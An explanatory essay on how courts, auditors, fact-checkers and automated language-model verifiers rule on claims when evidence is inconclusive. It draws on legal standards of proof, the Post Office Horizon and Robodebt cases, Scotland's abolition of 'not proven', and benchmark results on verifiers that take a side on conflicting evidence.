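# Human and automated adjudication when evidence is inconclusive: who should decide and how disagreement is recorded

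## What makes evidence inconclusive, and who rules on it

Adjudication means ruling on a disputed claim. Many of these claims are about facts, such as whether the sea sank a ship, whether a company's inventory exists, whether a politician's figure is right, or whether an applicant for benefits earns as little as they reported. The adjudicator, the person or body with authority to rule, looks at the evidence and answers yes or no. Sometimes the evidence doesn't support either answer strongly enough, but the case still has to end, and the ship's insurer, for example, must either pay or refuse.

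Automated verifiers now do part of this work. A verifier takes a claim and some evidence and returns a verdict, sometimes with a confidence score. Many recent verifiers use large language models, the software behind chatbots. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), a study of language models as fact-checking judges, distinguishes producing a judgment from having the authority to make it the system's public output. A verifier produces a judgment, but the adjudicator, or a rule the adjudicator's institution has adopted, determines whether it counts as a ruling.

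Evidence is inconclusive when it does not meet the standard required for either answer. The claim itself may still be true or false, as *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out, even though the available evidence is insufficient to settle it.

### Missing evidence, conflicting evidence and unclear questions

Three different conditions can leave a claim unsettled, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

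Evidence may be inconclusive because some of it is missing. *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts an invented case that legal scholars have argued over for decades. A thousand people watched a rodeo for which the organiser had issued only 499 tickets, and the organiser sues one spectator for gate-crashing with no other evidence. The probability that he never paid is 0.501, yet a verdict against him seems unjust. One explanation draws on the economist John Maynard Keynes, who observed in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds to the "weight" behind a conclusion. In this case the probability is barely high enough for a verdict, and the evidence has almost no weight. The remedy is to look for more evidence, such as a ticket stub or a witness who stood at the gate.

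Evidence may also conflict. Xu's example is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. One finding in the file refutes the claim for healthy people in general, and another qualifies that refutation for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. Xu argues that more searching cannot resolve the conflict because no evidence was missing. The adjudicator has to weigh the two findings or report that they conflict.

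This is right when the file is closed, as it is in a benchmark. When more evidence can be gathered, a newer or better source sometimes settles a conflict, as Xu allows. Auditors in the United States have a duty to try to settle it. Under *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an auditor who finds two sources inconsistent should perform whatever procedures are necessary to resolve the matter. If that effort fails, the remaining options are to weigh the conflict or report it.

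Some conflicts come mostly from the claim itself rather than the sources. *CoVer* (2026), a paper on verifying claims against contradictory evidence, distinguishes documents that disagree about a single fact from compound claims whose parts earn different verdicts. For example, a claim might quote somebody correctly but get the cause of an event wrong. The evidence on each part can be clear, but the adjudicator lacks a rule for combining the verdicts.

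Evidence can also be inconclusive because the question is unclear. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how language models handle contradictory sources, uses the question "What year was the University of Warsaw established?" Some evidence gives 1816 and other passages suggest other years. The documents may agree on the events and differ only on what counts as establishing a university, which more archival research can't settle. Someone has to choose a criterion and then ask again. The mask claim is partly unclear in the same way, and splitting it into one claim about healthy wearers and another about lung patients removes much of the conflict. It makes sense to check a claim's wording before starting a longer search.

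Automated verifiers do not sort these conditions uniformly. In *ClaimCheck* (2025), a fact-checking system built on small language models, the label "Not Enough Evidence" covers both claims for which a thorough search found nothing relevant and claims too vague to evaluate. A person who receives that label cannot tell whether to search further or rephrase the claim. Its instructions also count a claim as refuted when no credible source supports it, a case that is hard to distinguish from a search that found nothing relevant.

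*LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedic claims drawn from a language model, has the opposite rule. If the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the verdict must be "insufficient", and "refuted" requires a statement that contradicts the claim. Without this rule, according to the paper, a naive judge treats missing evidence as contradiction and overcounts false claims. The harsher rule has some merit too, at least for viral rumours, which are often inventions that no credible source bothered to deny. But an unsupported claim can be marked "refuted" in one system and "insufficient" in the other, and anyone who reads only the verdict will not know why.

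### What a court does with doubt

Courts have an established way of deciding cases when the evidence is inconclusive. The *Popi M*, a run-down cargo ship built in 1952, sank off Algeria in light winds and calm seas on 5 August 1978, after water poured into the engine room through a hole in its side. The owners claimed on their insurance for a loss by "perils of the sea". After a twelve-day hearing the trial judge found for them, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed both decisions in *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (1985). Nobody in that appeal disputed how the water got in or how it spread, but the cause of the hole remained in doubt.

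Three terms are needed to explain why the owners lost. The first, the standard of proof, is how probable a claim must be before the adjudicator may treat it as established. English civil courts use the balance of probabilities, which in numerical terms means a probability above 0.5. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Writers often put that at 0.9 or 0.95 for the sake of discussion, though courts have avoided naming a figure. The right figure depends on how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

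The burden of proof determines which side loses if the standard is not met. In the *Popi M* case, the owners bore it throughout. Lord Brandon wrote that the underwriters could suggest another cause for the hole, but did not have to suggest or prove one. The default outcome is what happens when nothing is established, which in this case meant that the underwriters did not pay.

Lord Brandon added, in a passage of *The Popi M* that lawyers still cite, that a judge need not always make a finding one way or the other. The judge has a "third alternative", which is to hold that the party with the burden of proof has failed to discharge it. Lord Hoffmann seems to contradict this in *In re B (Children)*, a 2008 child-protection case. He said that the law has only the values 0 and 1, with no room for a finding that something *might* have happened. If the party with the burden leaves the tribunal in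 doubt, the tribunal must treat the fact as not having happened.

The two passages are more compatible than they first appear, because Lord Brandon describes what a judge may honestly say about the evidence and Lord Hoffmann describes the legal effect of the answer. Either way, the result does not reflect the judge's doubt. In the 2008 case, the judge could not decide whether the alleged abuse had taken place, and the House of Lords unanimously rejected the suggestion that a "real possibility" of abuse would be enough, as the UK Supreme Court recalled a year later in *Re S-B (Children)*. The rule gives everyone involved a definite answer, but it can be uncomfortable, because an allegation with a 40% chance of being true has the same legal standing, as a past fact, as one that nobody believes.

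### Auditors and fact-checkers

An external auditor is an accountant from outside a company who rules on whether its financial statements present its position fairly. The company's managers assert, explicitly or by implication, that the inventory exists, that the accounts include every transaction and that the values are appropriate. The auditor gathers evidence on these assertions, which under the PCAOB's standard includes information that contradicts management. The auditor needs enough relevant and reliable evidence, and gathering more of the same kind does not make up for poor quality. The auditor's report states the ruling as one of several types of opinion, some of which are for cases where the evidence was inadequate.

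The auditor of a listed US company reports to the audit committee, a group of the company's directors who must be independent of its management. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made this committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, with the power to dismiss the firm, because an auditor who sees the managers as the employer may hesitate to raise concerns about them. The committee also resolves disagreements between management and the auditor over financial reporting, such as an argument about a doubtful figure, whereas many procedures for disputed facts don't assign anyone to resolve them.

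PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates public statements on a six-step scale from True to Pants on Fire, with no rating for "unproven". WRAL, a North Carolina broadcaster, publishes a version of the rating guide, *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*, which puts the burden of proof on the speaker. Under PolitiFact's statement of principles, a writer researches the claim and recommends a rating, and a panel of at least three editors decides. The editors go by the information available when the speaker made the statement. They consider the parts of a compound claim, then give it one overall rating. Jacobson, a PolitiFact journalist, told iMEdD Lab that three editors have a vote but usually reach consensus without using it.

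The direct consequence of a bad rating is embarrassment, but on Facebook there can be others. Under the fact-checking programme run by Facebook's owner, Meta, posts that a partner rated false carried prominent labels, and Meta used the rating as a signal to show them to fewer people. Meta has ended the programme in the United States, but Indicator, a news site, reported in early 2026 that it had renewed many of its contracts elsewhere through the end of that year.

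Indicator also described a study for which a researcher spent 18 months working inside the fact-checking unit of AFP, the French newswire. The unit left some claims unchecked because it could not find definitive evidence, and others for lack of time. A fact-checker picks the cases and, unlike a judge at the end of a trial, can decline to rule when the evidence is inconclusive. The post then keeps circulating without a fact-checker's label.

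### Four ways to divide the work

People and software can share a decision in four basic ways. In the simplest, a person decides alone, as the trial judge did in the *Popi M* case.

In the next arrangement, a person decides with machine advice. In 2017 the police in Durham, in the north of England, began to use a tool called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the other evidence is called automation bias, and one scholar, Wagner, calls the resulting arrangement "quasi-automation". The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the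 organisation should treat the system as though it were operating on its own. That seems sensible, since an outsider can learn very little about who is really deciding from the human's job description.

A machine can also decide most cases and pass on the rest. The EDPS gives the example of a system for welfare claims that alerts a caseworker when income records conflict with the declared income, or when an applicant's hardship is undocumented, and hands over control if necessary. Abstention means that a verifier answers neither yes nor no, and deferral means that a case passes from the verifier to a human adjudicator. One can happen without the other. For example, an agency might program its system to reject by default every application on which the verifier abstains, without human review.

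The traditional trigger for deferral is low confidence. Under Chow's rule, which comes from 1957 work on character recognition, the machine abstains when no answer's probability reaches a set threshold. But a verifier can be confident even when the evidence plainly conflicts. In Xu's test, a panel of three language models was given both findings about masks and could have chosen the label for conflicting evidence. It returned "refutes" with a mean confidence of 0.96, so no ordinary confidence threshold would have sent the claim to a person. The EDPS's more basic concern is that some systems have no explicit mechanism for handing over a case, however uncertain the output, so staff who expect to receive the hard cases may never receive them.

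Finally, a machine can decide alone, though the law restricts this for some kinds of decision. England's exam grading in 2020 came close to this. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

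These examples do not show that people should be left in charge, because experienced judges also make mistakes with inconclusive evidence. In the *Popi M* case, two courts drew an inference that the House of Lords held they were not entitled to draw. Software has the advantage of applying the same rule to every file, but any mistake in the rule is repeated each time. Combining people and software does not reliably give the best of each. Crootof and colleagues, whom the EDPS quotes, warn that a hybrid can combine human slowness and bias with the inflexibility of an algorithm. The choice depends on error rates, the consequences and who bears them, all of which differ a good deal between a parking fine and a child-protection order.

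To make that choice, an institution has to work in a certain order. It first sets the standard of proof and the default outcome, because without a standard nobody can say which evidence is inconclusive. Next it tests the verifier on unsettled claims and uses the results to choose which cases go to people. Cases that law or principle reserves for people go to them regardless of the results. The institution then decides who sits on a panel, how the panel settles a split, and how reviewers form their own view before the machine's verdict can influence them. The decision record comes next, including any dissent, which is a recorded disagreement by someone who took part. Appeals and audits come last because both depend on what the record contains.

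## Choosing the standard of proof and the outcome for an unproved claim

An adjudicator can mistakenly accept a false claim or reject a true one. An institution that can estimate how much worse one mistake is than the other can derive its standard of proof from that estimate.

### Deriving a standard from the cost of mistakes

Let C1 be the cost of wrongly accepting a claim, C2 the cost of wrongly rejecting it, and p the probability that the claim is true given the evidence. Someone who accepts the claim will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1. Rejecting it is a mistake only if the claim is true, which gives an expected cost of p × C2. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

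(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this kind of reasoning to trials in 1968. If accepting a false claim is as harmful as rejecting a true one, the standard of proof is a probability of 0.5. If it is nine times as harmful, the standard is 0.9. A claim that is 80% likely to be true should then still fail, because accepting it has an expected harm of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for rejecting it.

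The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a chosen standard how much worse one error is considered than the other. Requiring 95% certainty means treating a wrongful finding as 19 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, the standard is 10/11, or about 0.91. The actual ratio of guilty people freed to innocent people convicted depends on whom prosecutors bring to trial and how good the evidence usually is, so a court using this standard would not necessarily free ten guilty people for every innocent one it convicted.

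The mathematics requires a value judgment about how bad each kind of error would be, and the people on either side of a dispute will often judge this differently. A software vendor cannot settle the question by quoting an accuracy rate. Biedermann and Lau (2024), in *Decisionalizing the problem of reliance on expert and machine evidence*, treat reliance on a machine's output as a decision that depends on how likely the output is to be correct in the case at hand and how bad it would be to rely on it if it were wrong. They distinguish this decision from whether a court should admit the output and from the final ruling. For example, a juror might accept a program's finding that the defendant left the fingermark on a weapon and still doubt that the defendant is the murderer.

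The main legal standards fit the formula fairly well, if one accepts the rough figures that writers attach to them.

| Standard | Typical use | Rough probability | Implied ratio of C1 to C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities ("preponderance of the evidence" in the US) | Most civil claims | Above 0.5 | 1 to 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | In the US, committing someone to a psychiatric hospital or ending parental rights | Around 0.75 | 3 to 1 |
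| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions | 0.9 to 0.95 | 9 to 1, up to 19 to 1 |

English civil courts have no middle standard. In the 2008 child-protection case *In re B*, Baroness Hale said that the standard of proof should not change with the seriousness of an allegation or its consequences. Her reasoning is still compatible with the formula that sets the standard by comparing the harms of the two possible errors. A wrong finding can break up a family, and a wrong refusal can leave a child with an abuser. If those harms are roughly equal, the formula gives 0.5 even when both are very severe.

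Some benefit systems instead favor the claimant. Under American law on veterans' benefits, when the evidence for and against a claim is approximately balanced, the veteran gets the benefit of the doubt and the government pays.

### When the number is met and the verdict still seems wrong

In the rodeo case, 501 of a thousand spectators had not paid. A formula that treats both kinds of error as equally bad implies that the organiser should win against the one spectator he sued, and by the same reasoning against all thousand. A court that found against everybody would make slightly fewer mistakes than one that found for everybody, 499 rather than 501, but it would make 499 people pay twice.

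A higher standard of proof does not remove the problem. The law professor Charles Nesson imagined a prison yard in which 24 of 25 prisoners killed a guard while the other hid, and nobody could tell which one hid. The probability that any given prisoner took part is 0.96, which is above most estimates of the threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt, but few people would convict on that figure alone.

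David Kaye argued in 1979 that the probability in the rodeo puzzle is lower than 0.501. An organiser with a good claim could usually find better evidence than a ticket count, so his failure to produce it is a reason to doubt him. This argument is persuasive when a party could have got more evidence, but it doesn't help with the prison yard if no more evidence was available.

In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different explanation. The ticket count would have been the same whether or not this spectator had paid, but an honest witness at the gate would probably have given a different account in each case. They call evidence like the witness's account sensitive. They also argue that people have little reason to buy a ticket if the court will rule based on the ticket count whether or not they bought one.

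Other writers think the intuition is a bias. Eyewitnesses make errors too, and a court that rejects statistical evidence with a probability of 96% but accepts a witness who is right 80% of the time will make more mistakes. Courts also convict on DNA evidence, which depends on statistics. But a DNA test is sensitive in the relevant sense, because it would very probably have excluded the defendant if the sample had come from someone else. An institution that uses software can apply a practical version of this sensitivity test by asking whether the output would have been different if the facts about the person had been different.

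### Why a court has to rule anyway

A court that declined to rule because the evidence was inconclusive would in effect decide for the defendant, since the claimant would get nothing. The parties would also have nowhere else to take the dispute. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to rule because the law is silent or obscure may be prosecuted for denial of justice. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, also bars judges from refusing to rule because the parties' evidence is insufficient.

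The burden of proof lets a judge decide a case without pretending to know what happened. Lord Brandon called this the "third alternative" in the *Popi M* case, where the ship's owners lost because they had not proved their claim. If judges really worked with precise probabilities, the burden in a civil case would matter only when the probability that the claim was true was exactly 0.5. It matters much more often than that, because a judge with thin evidence may have no figure to compare with 0.5.

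Lawyers distinguish two burdens. The legal burden is the duty to prove the claim, and in a criminal trial it nearly always stays with the prosecution. The evidential burden is the lighter duty to produce enough evidence to make an issue worth deciding. A defendant who pleads self-defence in England has to point to some evidence of it, and then the prosecution must disprove it. Under a presumption, a court accepts a fact until someone produces evidence against it, so whoever disputes the fact bears an evidential burden. This is a reasonable shortcut if that person can get the evidence.

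### Scotland gives up its third verdict

Until the end of 2025, Scottish juries could choose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven". The last two were both acquittals with the same legal effect, but "not proven" let a jury express its doubt.

The Scottish Parliament voted to abolish the "not proven" verdict on 17 September 2025, by 71 votes to 46 with one abstention, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *New laws send criminal justice system into uncharted waters* (2025). The statutory text, *Criminal juries and verdicts* (2025), came into force on 1 January 2026 and leaves only "guilty" and "not guilty". It also raises the number of votes needed to convict from eight of 15 jurors to ten. If the jury shrinks, through illness for example, a conviction takes ten votes of 14, nine of 13 or eight of 12. If too few jurors vote guilty, the jury must acquit, so a nine-to-six vote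 for guilt now results in an acquittal instead of a conviction.

Angela Constance, then Justice Secretary, gave the Scottish Government's reasons in *Abolition of not proven verdict*. She said the verdict was widely misunderstood, had no statutory definition, and denied complainers (the Scottish term for alleged victims) clarity and closure while leaving a stigma on the accused. The government described the larger majority as a balancing measure.

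The Law Society of Scotland, which represents solicitors, wanted to keep the not proven verdict as a safeguard against miscarriages of justice. In its *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025), Stuart Munro, who chairs its criminal law committee, acknowledged that a larger jury majority is now needed to convict, but said it was still well below the unanimity or near unanimity that England and Wales require.

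The government's complaint about confusion is reasonable, since a verdict that nobody can define is a poor way to record doubt. The safeguard argument is harder to assess. If some jurors used "not proven" as a compromise when they would otherwise have convicted, abolishing it could lead to more convictions, but the higher majority makes conviction harder. Scotland changed both rules on the same day, so it will be hard to separate their effects using the overall conviction rate. The government has brought in measures to allow more detailed research into jury deliberations, which may help. The reforms apply only to trials that had not properly begun by 1 January. WS Society's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2026) notes that other parts of the Act were not yet in force in June 2026.

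### How an auditor can decline

An auditor can decline to decide a claim. Including this option in the formula takes one more term, d, the loss from giving no answer. Declining is the best choice when d is lower than both the expected loss from accepting and the expected loss from rejecting. If either mistake has a loss of 10 and declining has a loss of 2, the auditor should accept a claim above a probability of 0.8, reject it below 0.2, and decline in between. The middle band narrows as d rises and disappears when d reaches 5. A court's d is very high, so it has one threshold instead of two.

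The auditing profession doesn't use numbers like these, but its rules have a similar structure. International Standard on Auditing 705 governs what an auditor reports when the accounts are misstated or the auditor could not get enough evidence to tell. The Irish regulator's text, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), applies to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, though auditors may adopt it early. The choice of opinion depends on which of the two problems the auditor has found and how far its effects, or possible effects, spread.

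| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are misstated | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A matter is material if it could influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. It is pervasive if its effects extend beyond particular items, if the items it affects make up a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if it concerns a disclosure that readers need in order to understand the accounts.

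An invented furniture wholesaler has total assets of €10 million, including €1.5 million of stock, and an annual profit of €800,000. Its auditor finds that the company has valued its stock at cost, although some of it will sell for €200,000 less than it cost. The overvaluation is material because it equals a quarter of the profit, but it affects only stock and the figures that depend on it. The auditor therefore gives a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair "except for the effects of" the overvaluation.

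If the wholesaler has instead left a large, loss-making subsidiary out of its group accounts, almost every total is wrong. The auditor gives an adverse opinion, stating that the accounts do not present the company's position fairly.

Now suppose that the company appointed the auditor after the year-end stock count. The auditor might count the stock later and work backwards through sales and deliveries. If that provides enough evidence, there is nothing to report. If it doesn't, the auditor can't tell whether the stock figure is right. An auditor who judges that any error would be contained gives a qualified opinion with the words "except for the *possible* effects". In the opinion's formula, only the word "possible" distinguishes this case from one where the auditor has found an error, but the auditor must explain the reason in the next section of the report.

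Finally, a fire destroys the accounting records, and the auditor cannot verify the stock, the sales or what customers owe. The possible effects are pervasive, so the auditor issues a disclaimer, stating that they give no opinion and why. A single unverified item can also lead to a disclaimer if it is large enough, as in one of IAASA's sample reports. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether our wholesaler's stock, at 15% of its assets, counts as a substantial proportion.

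If a decision-maker can decline to rule, a dishonest party has a reason to withhold evidence. Managers with something to hide might prefer a disclaimer of opinion to an adverse opinion. The auditing standard ISA 705 covers cases where management blocks a procedure, for example by keeping the auditor away from the stock count. If the auditor expects to have to qualify or disclaim the opinion as a result, the auditor must ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor normally tells the people who oversee management and looks for another source of evidence. If there is none and the possible effects on the accounts are pervasive, the auditor must resign where the law and the timing allow, and otherwise disclaim. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts also cannot declare selected parts of them sound.

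### The fact-checker's "unproven"

Fact-checkers disagree about whether to have a label for claims they can't settle. Africa Check uses "unproven" when the available evidence neither proves nor disproves a statement. Snopes uses the same label for claims that have too little evidence to be established as true but can't be definitively proved false. The *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column had "verdict pending", which implied that the doubt was temporary.

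PolitiFact has no "unproven" label, which matters when a politician invents a statistic about something nobody has measured. Africa Check can place the claim between true and false, whereas PolitiFact can count the lack of support against the speaker. PolitiFact's approach discourages people from making things up but risks marking down a claim that later turns out to be right. An "unproven" rating describes the evidence more accurately but is more lenient on careless speakers.

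The better choice probably depends on who made the claim. A minister with a staff of researchers can reasonably be expected to have a source, but a person passing on a rumour about a new disease usually can't. Either way, the label should come with an explanation of what evidence is missing, as it must in an auditor's report.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) quotes the classic wording of this presumption, which refers to "mechanical instruments". The presumption is sensible for a weighing scale, since a broken scale tends to be wrong for everyone and a second scale will reveal the error. But large software systems can work for almost every user and fail for a few, in conditions that are difficult to reproduce.

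For a time the law was stricter. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made computer evidence inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly. Prosecutions could fail on this technical requirement alone, and according to Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted it removed. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repeal in 1997. The repeal took effect in 2000, and the presumption then applied instead.

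The Post Office was by then installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run those branches, saw shortfalls in its figures that they could not explain. Law Gazette reports that more than 900 were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from a system that was not working properly. Other accounts give that as the number prosecuted.

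In principle, a subpostmaster could rebut the presumption. According to the Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, once someone shows that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on it must prove that it was working. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that anyone without access to the system is unlikely to have the evidence needed to show a possible fault. The lawyers for Seema Misra, a subpostmaster convicted in 2010, asked repeatedly for more information about Horizon.

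In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and held that the Post Office had effectively tried to reverse the burden of proof. The court said that defendants were "inevitably unable to discharge that improper burden" (quoted in infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal*). It also said that every successful prosecution appeared to confirm that Horizon was reliable, which made the next defendant less believable.

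Even if the software had been nearly always right, a shortfall alone would not have proved theft. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 branches balance their accounts each month, the software creates a false shortfall in one account in a thousand, and ten subpostmasters a month steal. About 20 shortfalls appear each month, and half of them are false. The software is right for 99.9% of the honest branches, but the prosecutor sees only the accounts with shortfalls, which include all of the software's mistakes. The probability that a given shortfall reflects theft is therefore only 0.5, far below any criminal standard.

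According to New Law Journal, the Ministry of Justice attributes the convictions to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence. Computer evidence is also now so common, including in rape and fraud cases, that a stricter rule could slow many trials. Both points are fair, but Infolaw regards non-disclosure as only part of the cause, and non-disclosure and the presumption that computers work reinforced each other. A prosecutor who can rely on that presumption benefits from withholding a system's records, which would have to be disclosed if the prosecutor had to prove that the system works.

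Parliament quashed hundreds of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024, but it has been slower to change the rule of evidence. The Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which closed in April 2025. The ministry wanted any reform to cover software-generated evidence, including AI output, but not material that a device merely records.

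In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed abolishing the presumption in an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Her text, in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. This largely answers the worry about delay, since most text messages and bank records would be admitted unchallenged. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and that criminal justice in such countries had not ground to a halt.

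Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, and he complained that this left the presumption in place. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron, who also supported the amendment, asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. Any new rules will have to address that problem.

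### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, put a similar burden on welfare recipients without a trial. Justice Beach (2026) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who failed to do so owed a debt.

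For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and then claim benefits for 13 fortnights while correctly reporting no income. The software averages the annual earnings of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, compares the resulting A$1,000 a fortnight with the reported zeros, and wrongly calculates that the person failed to declare A$13,000. The method was least accurate for people with irregular work, and it was used on them most often because they are more likely to need benefits.

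The government department's scheme had the same problem as the rodeo case. The average would have been the same whether or not the person had reported honestly, so it is insensitive evidence in Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's sense. It could reasonably have prompted an enquiry, but the scheme treated it as proof unless the recipient could explain it, sometimes using payslips that were years old.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each. It recovered around A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Human adjudicators had noticed the flaw, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in many decisions. The government continued the scheme despite those rulings and legal advice that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

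A 2021 settlement provided A$112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement for the failures* reports that the government also consented to declarations that decisions based solely on averaging were not validly made. A Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence about what officials had known, and the claimants added an allegation of misfeasance in public office, meaning a deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share, according to SBS. Payments are expected to start at the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

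## Testing how automated verifiers handle unsettled claims

Once an institution has set its standard of proof, it can test whether a verifier applies that standard. A verifier shows false certainty when it answers yes or no although the evidence leaves the claim open, as Robodebt's software did with averaged incomes. The opposite error is needless abstention, declining to judge a claim that the evidence settles. An overall accuracy figure combines the two errors, although they harm different people and need different fixes.

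### From search to verdict

Most evidence-based verifiers work in four steps. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) built such a system and measured the errors at each step.

1. **Retrieve.** The software searches a collection for passages that bear on the claim. Their system looks for matching words and for similar meanings, and keeps up to 40 candidates.
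2. **Select.** A ranking program compares the candidates with the claim and passes on at most eight.
3. **Judge.** A language model reads the claim and the selected passages. It returns a verdict and rates each passage as supporting or refuting the claim.
4. **Validate.** Fixed rules check that the parts of the reply fit together. If they don't, the software replaces the verdict with "not enough information".

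One invented example is the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Proving it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only the country's name with the claim, so the search may miss it. The selection step may drop it, or the model may fail to connect the three passages. Even if the model gets the answer right, a rule that requires a single passage to prove the claim may cancel the verdict. In all these cases, the user could see "not enough information."

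### What the test labels can bear

A test needs claims with known answers, including some where the right answer is "inconclusive". *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims checked by 50 fact-checking organisations. One annotator extracted each claim from a published fact-check and added missing context, such as a date or a place. Another turned the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answered them from web pages that predated the claim, and chose a label. A third chose a label after seeing only the claim, questions and answers. If the two labels differed, new annotators repeated the work. If the labels still differed, the team discarded the claim.

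The four labels are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last one also covers claims that are technically true but leave out important context, so a misleading statistic can get the same label as a real disagreement between sources. In the test set, 62% of claims are refuted, and each of the two inconclusive labels applies to only about 6%. A program that always answered "refuted" would be right 62% of the time, even though it would wrongly treat every unsettled claim as settled.

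To check the labels, the team had other annotators gather evidence and label 100 of the claims again. They reported the agreement as kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two people picking among four labels at random would agree on a quarter of the claims, so the reported kappa of 0.619 corresponds to agreement on about 71% of them ((0.714 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.619). Another version of the formula gives 0.503 because it accounts for most claims being refuted, which makes chance agreement more likely.

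Two rounds of human work produced different labels for about 29 claims in 100, so a verifier that disagrees with the labels about that often may be doing no worse than a second person. The figure is also of little use for judging unsettled claims in particular. As Xu points out, nobody has published the agreement for each label, and high agreement on refuted claims could hide poor agreement on conflicting ones. The discarded claims are also a problem, because those that annotators could not agree on are probably the most like an institution's hardest cases.

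Xu began an independent check of the "conflicting" label but did not finish it. In a trial round, two reviewers each read the same 20 claims. One judged three to be truly conflicting and the other judged two, with no overlap. They agreed on the other 15, which neither had picked. Because both picked so few, chance alone would have produced 78% agreement, and kappa was −0.136. A separate reading found that nine of the 20 claims had no definite meaning to check, usually because they lacked a time period or relied on an undefined word such as "unfair". Twenty claims are too few for a firm estimate, but the error rates in these studies are best read as rates of disagreement with a dataset's labels, some of which are doubtful.

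### Taking a side when the evidence conflicts

Xu's main experiment used 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled "conflicting". The models received the annotators' evidence directly, so a failed search could not explain a wrong verdict. The instructions also strongly favoured the right label. They listed four situations that call for "conflicting", ruled out reducing a mixed case to "refuted", and included three worked examples, all labelled "conflicting".

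A majority vote of three models still returned "supported" or "refuted" on 28 of the 150 claims (18.7%). Four newer models, tested individually, did so on 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. Xu also tried neutral instructions that only named and briefly explained the four labels, and ran the detailed instructions on 35 claims labelled "not enough evidence".

| Model | Took a side on conflicting claims, detailed instructions | The same, neutral instructions | Took a side on claims with not enough evidence |
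|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% |
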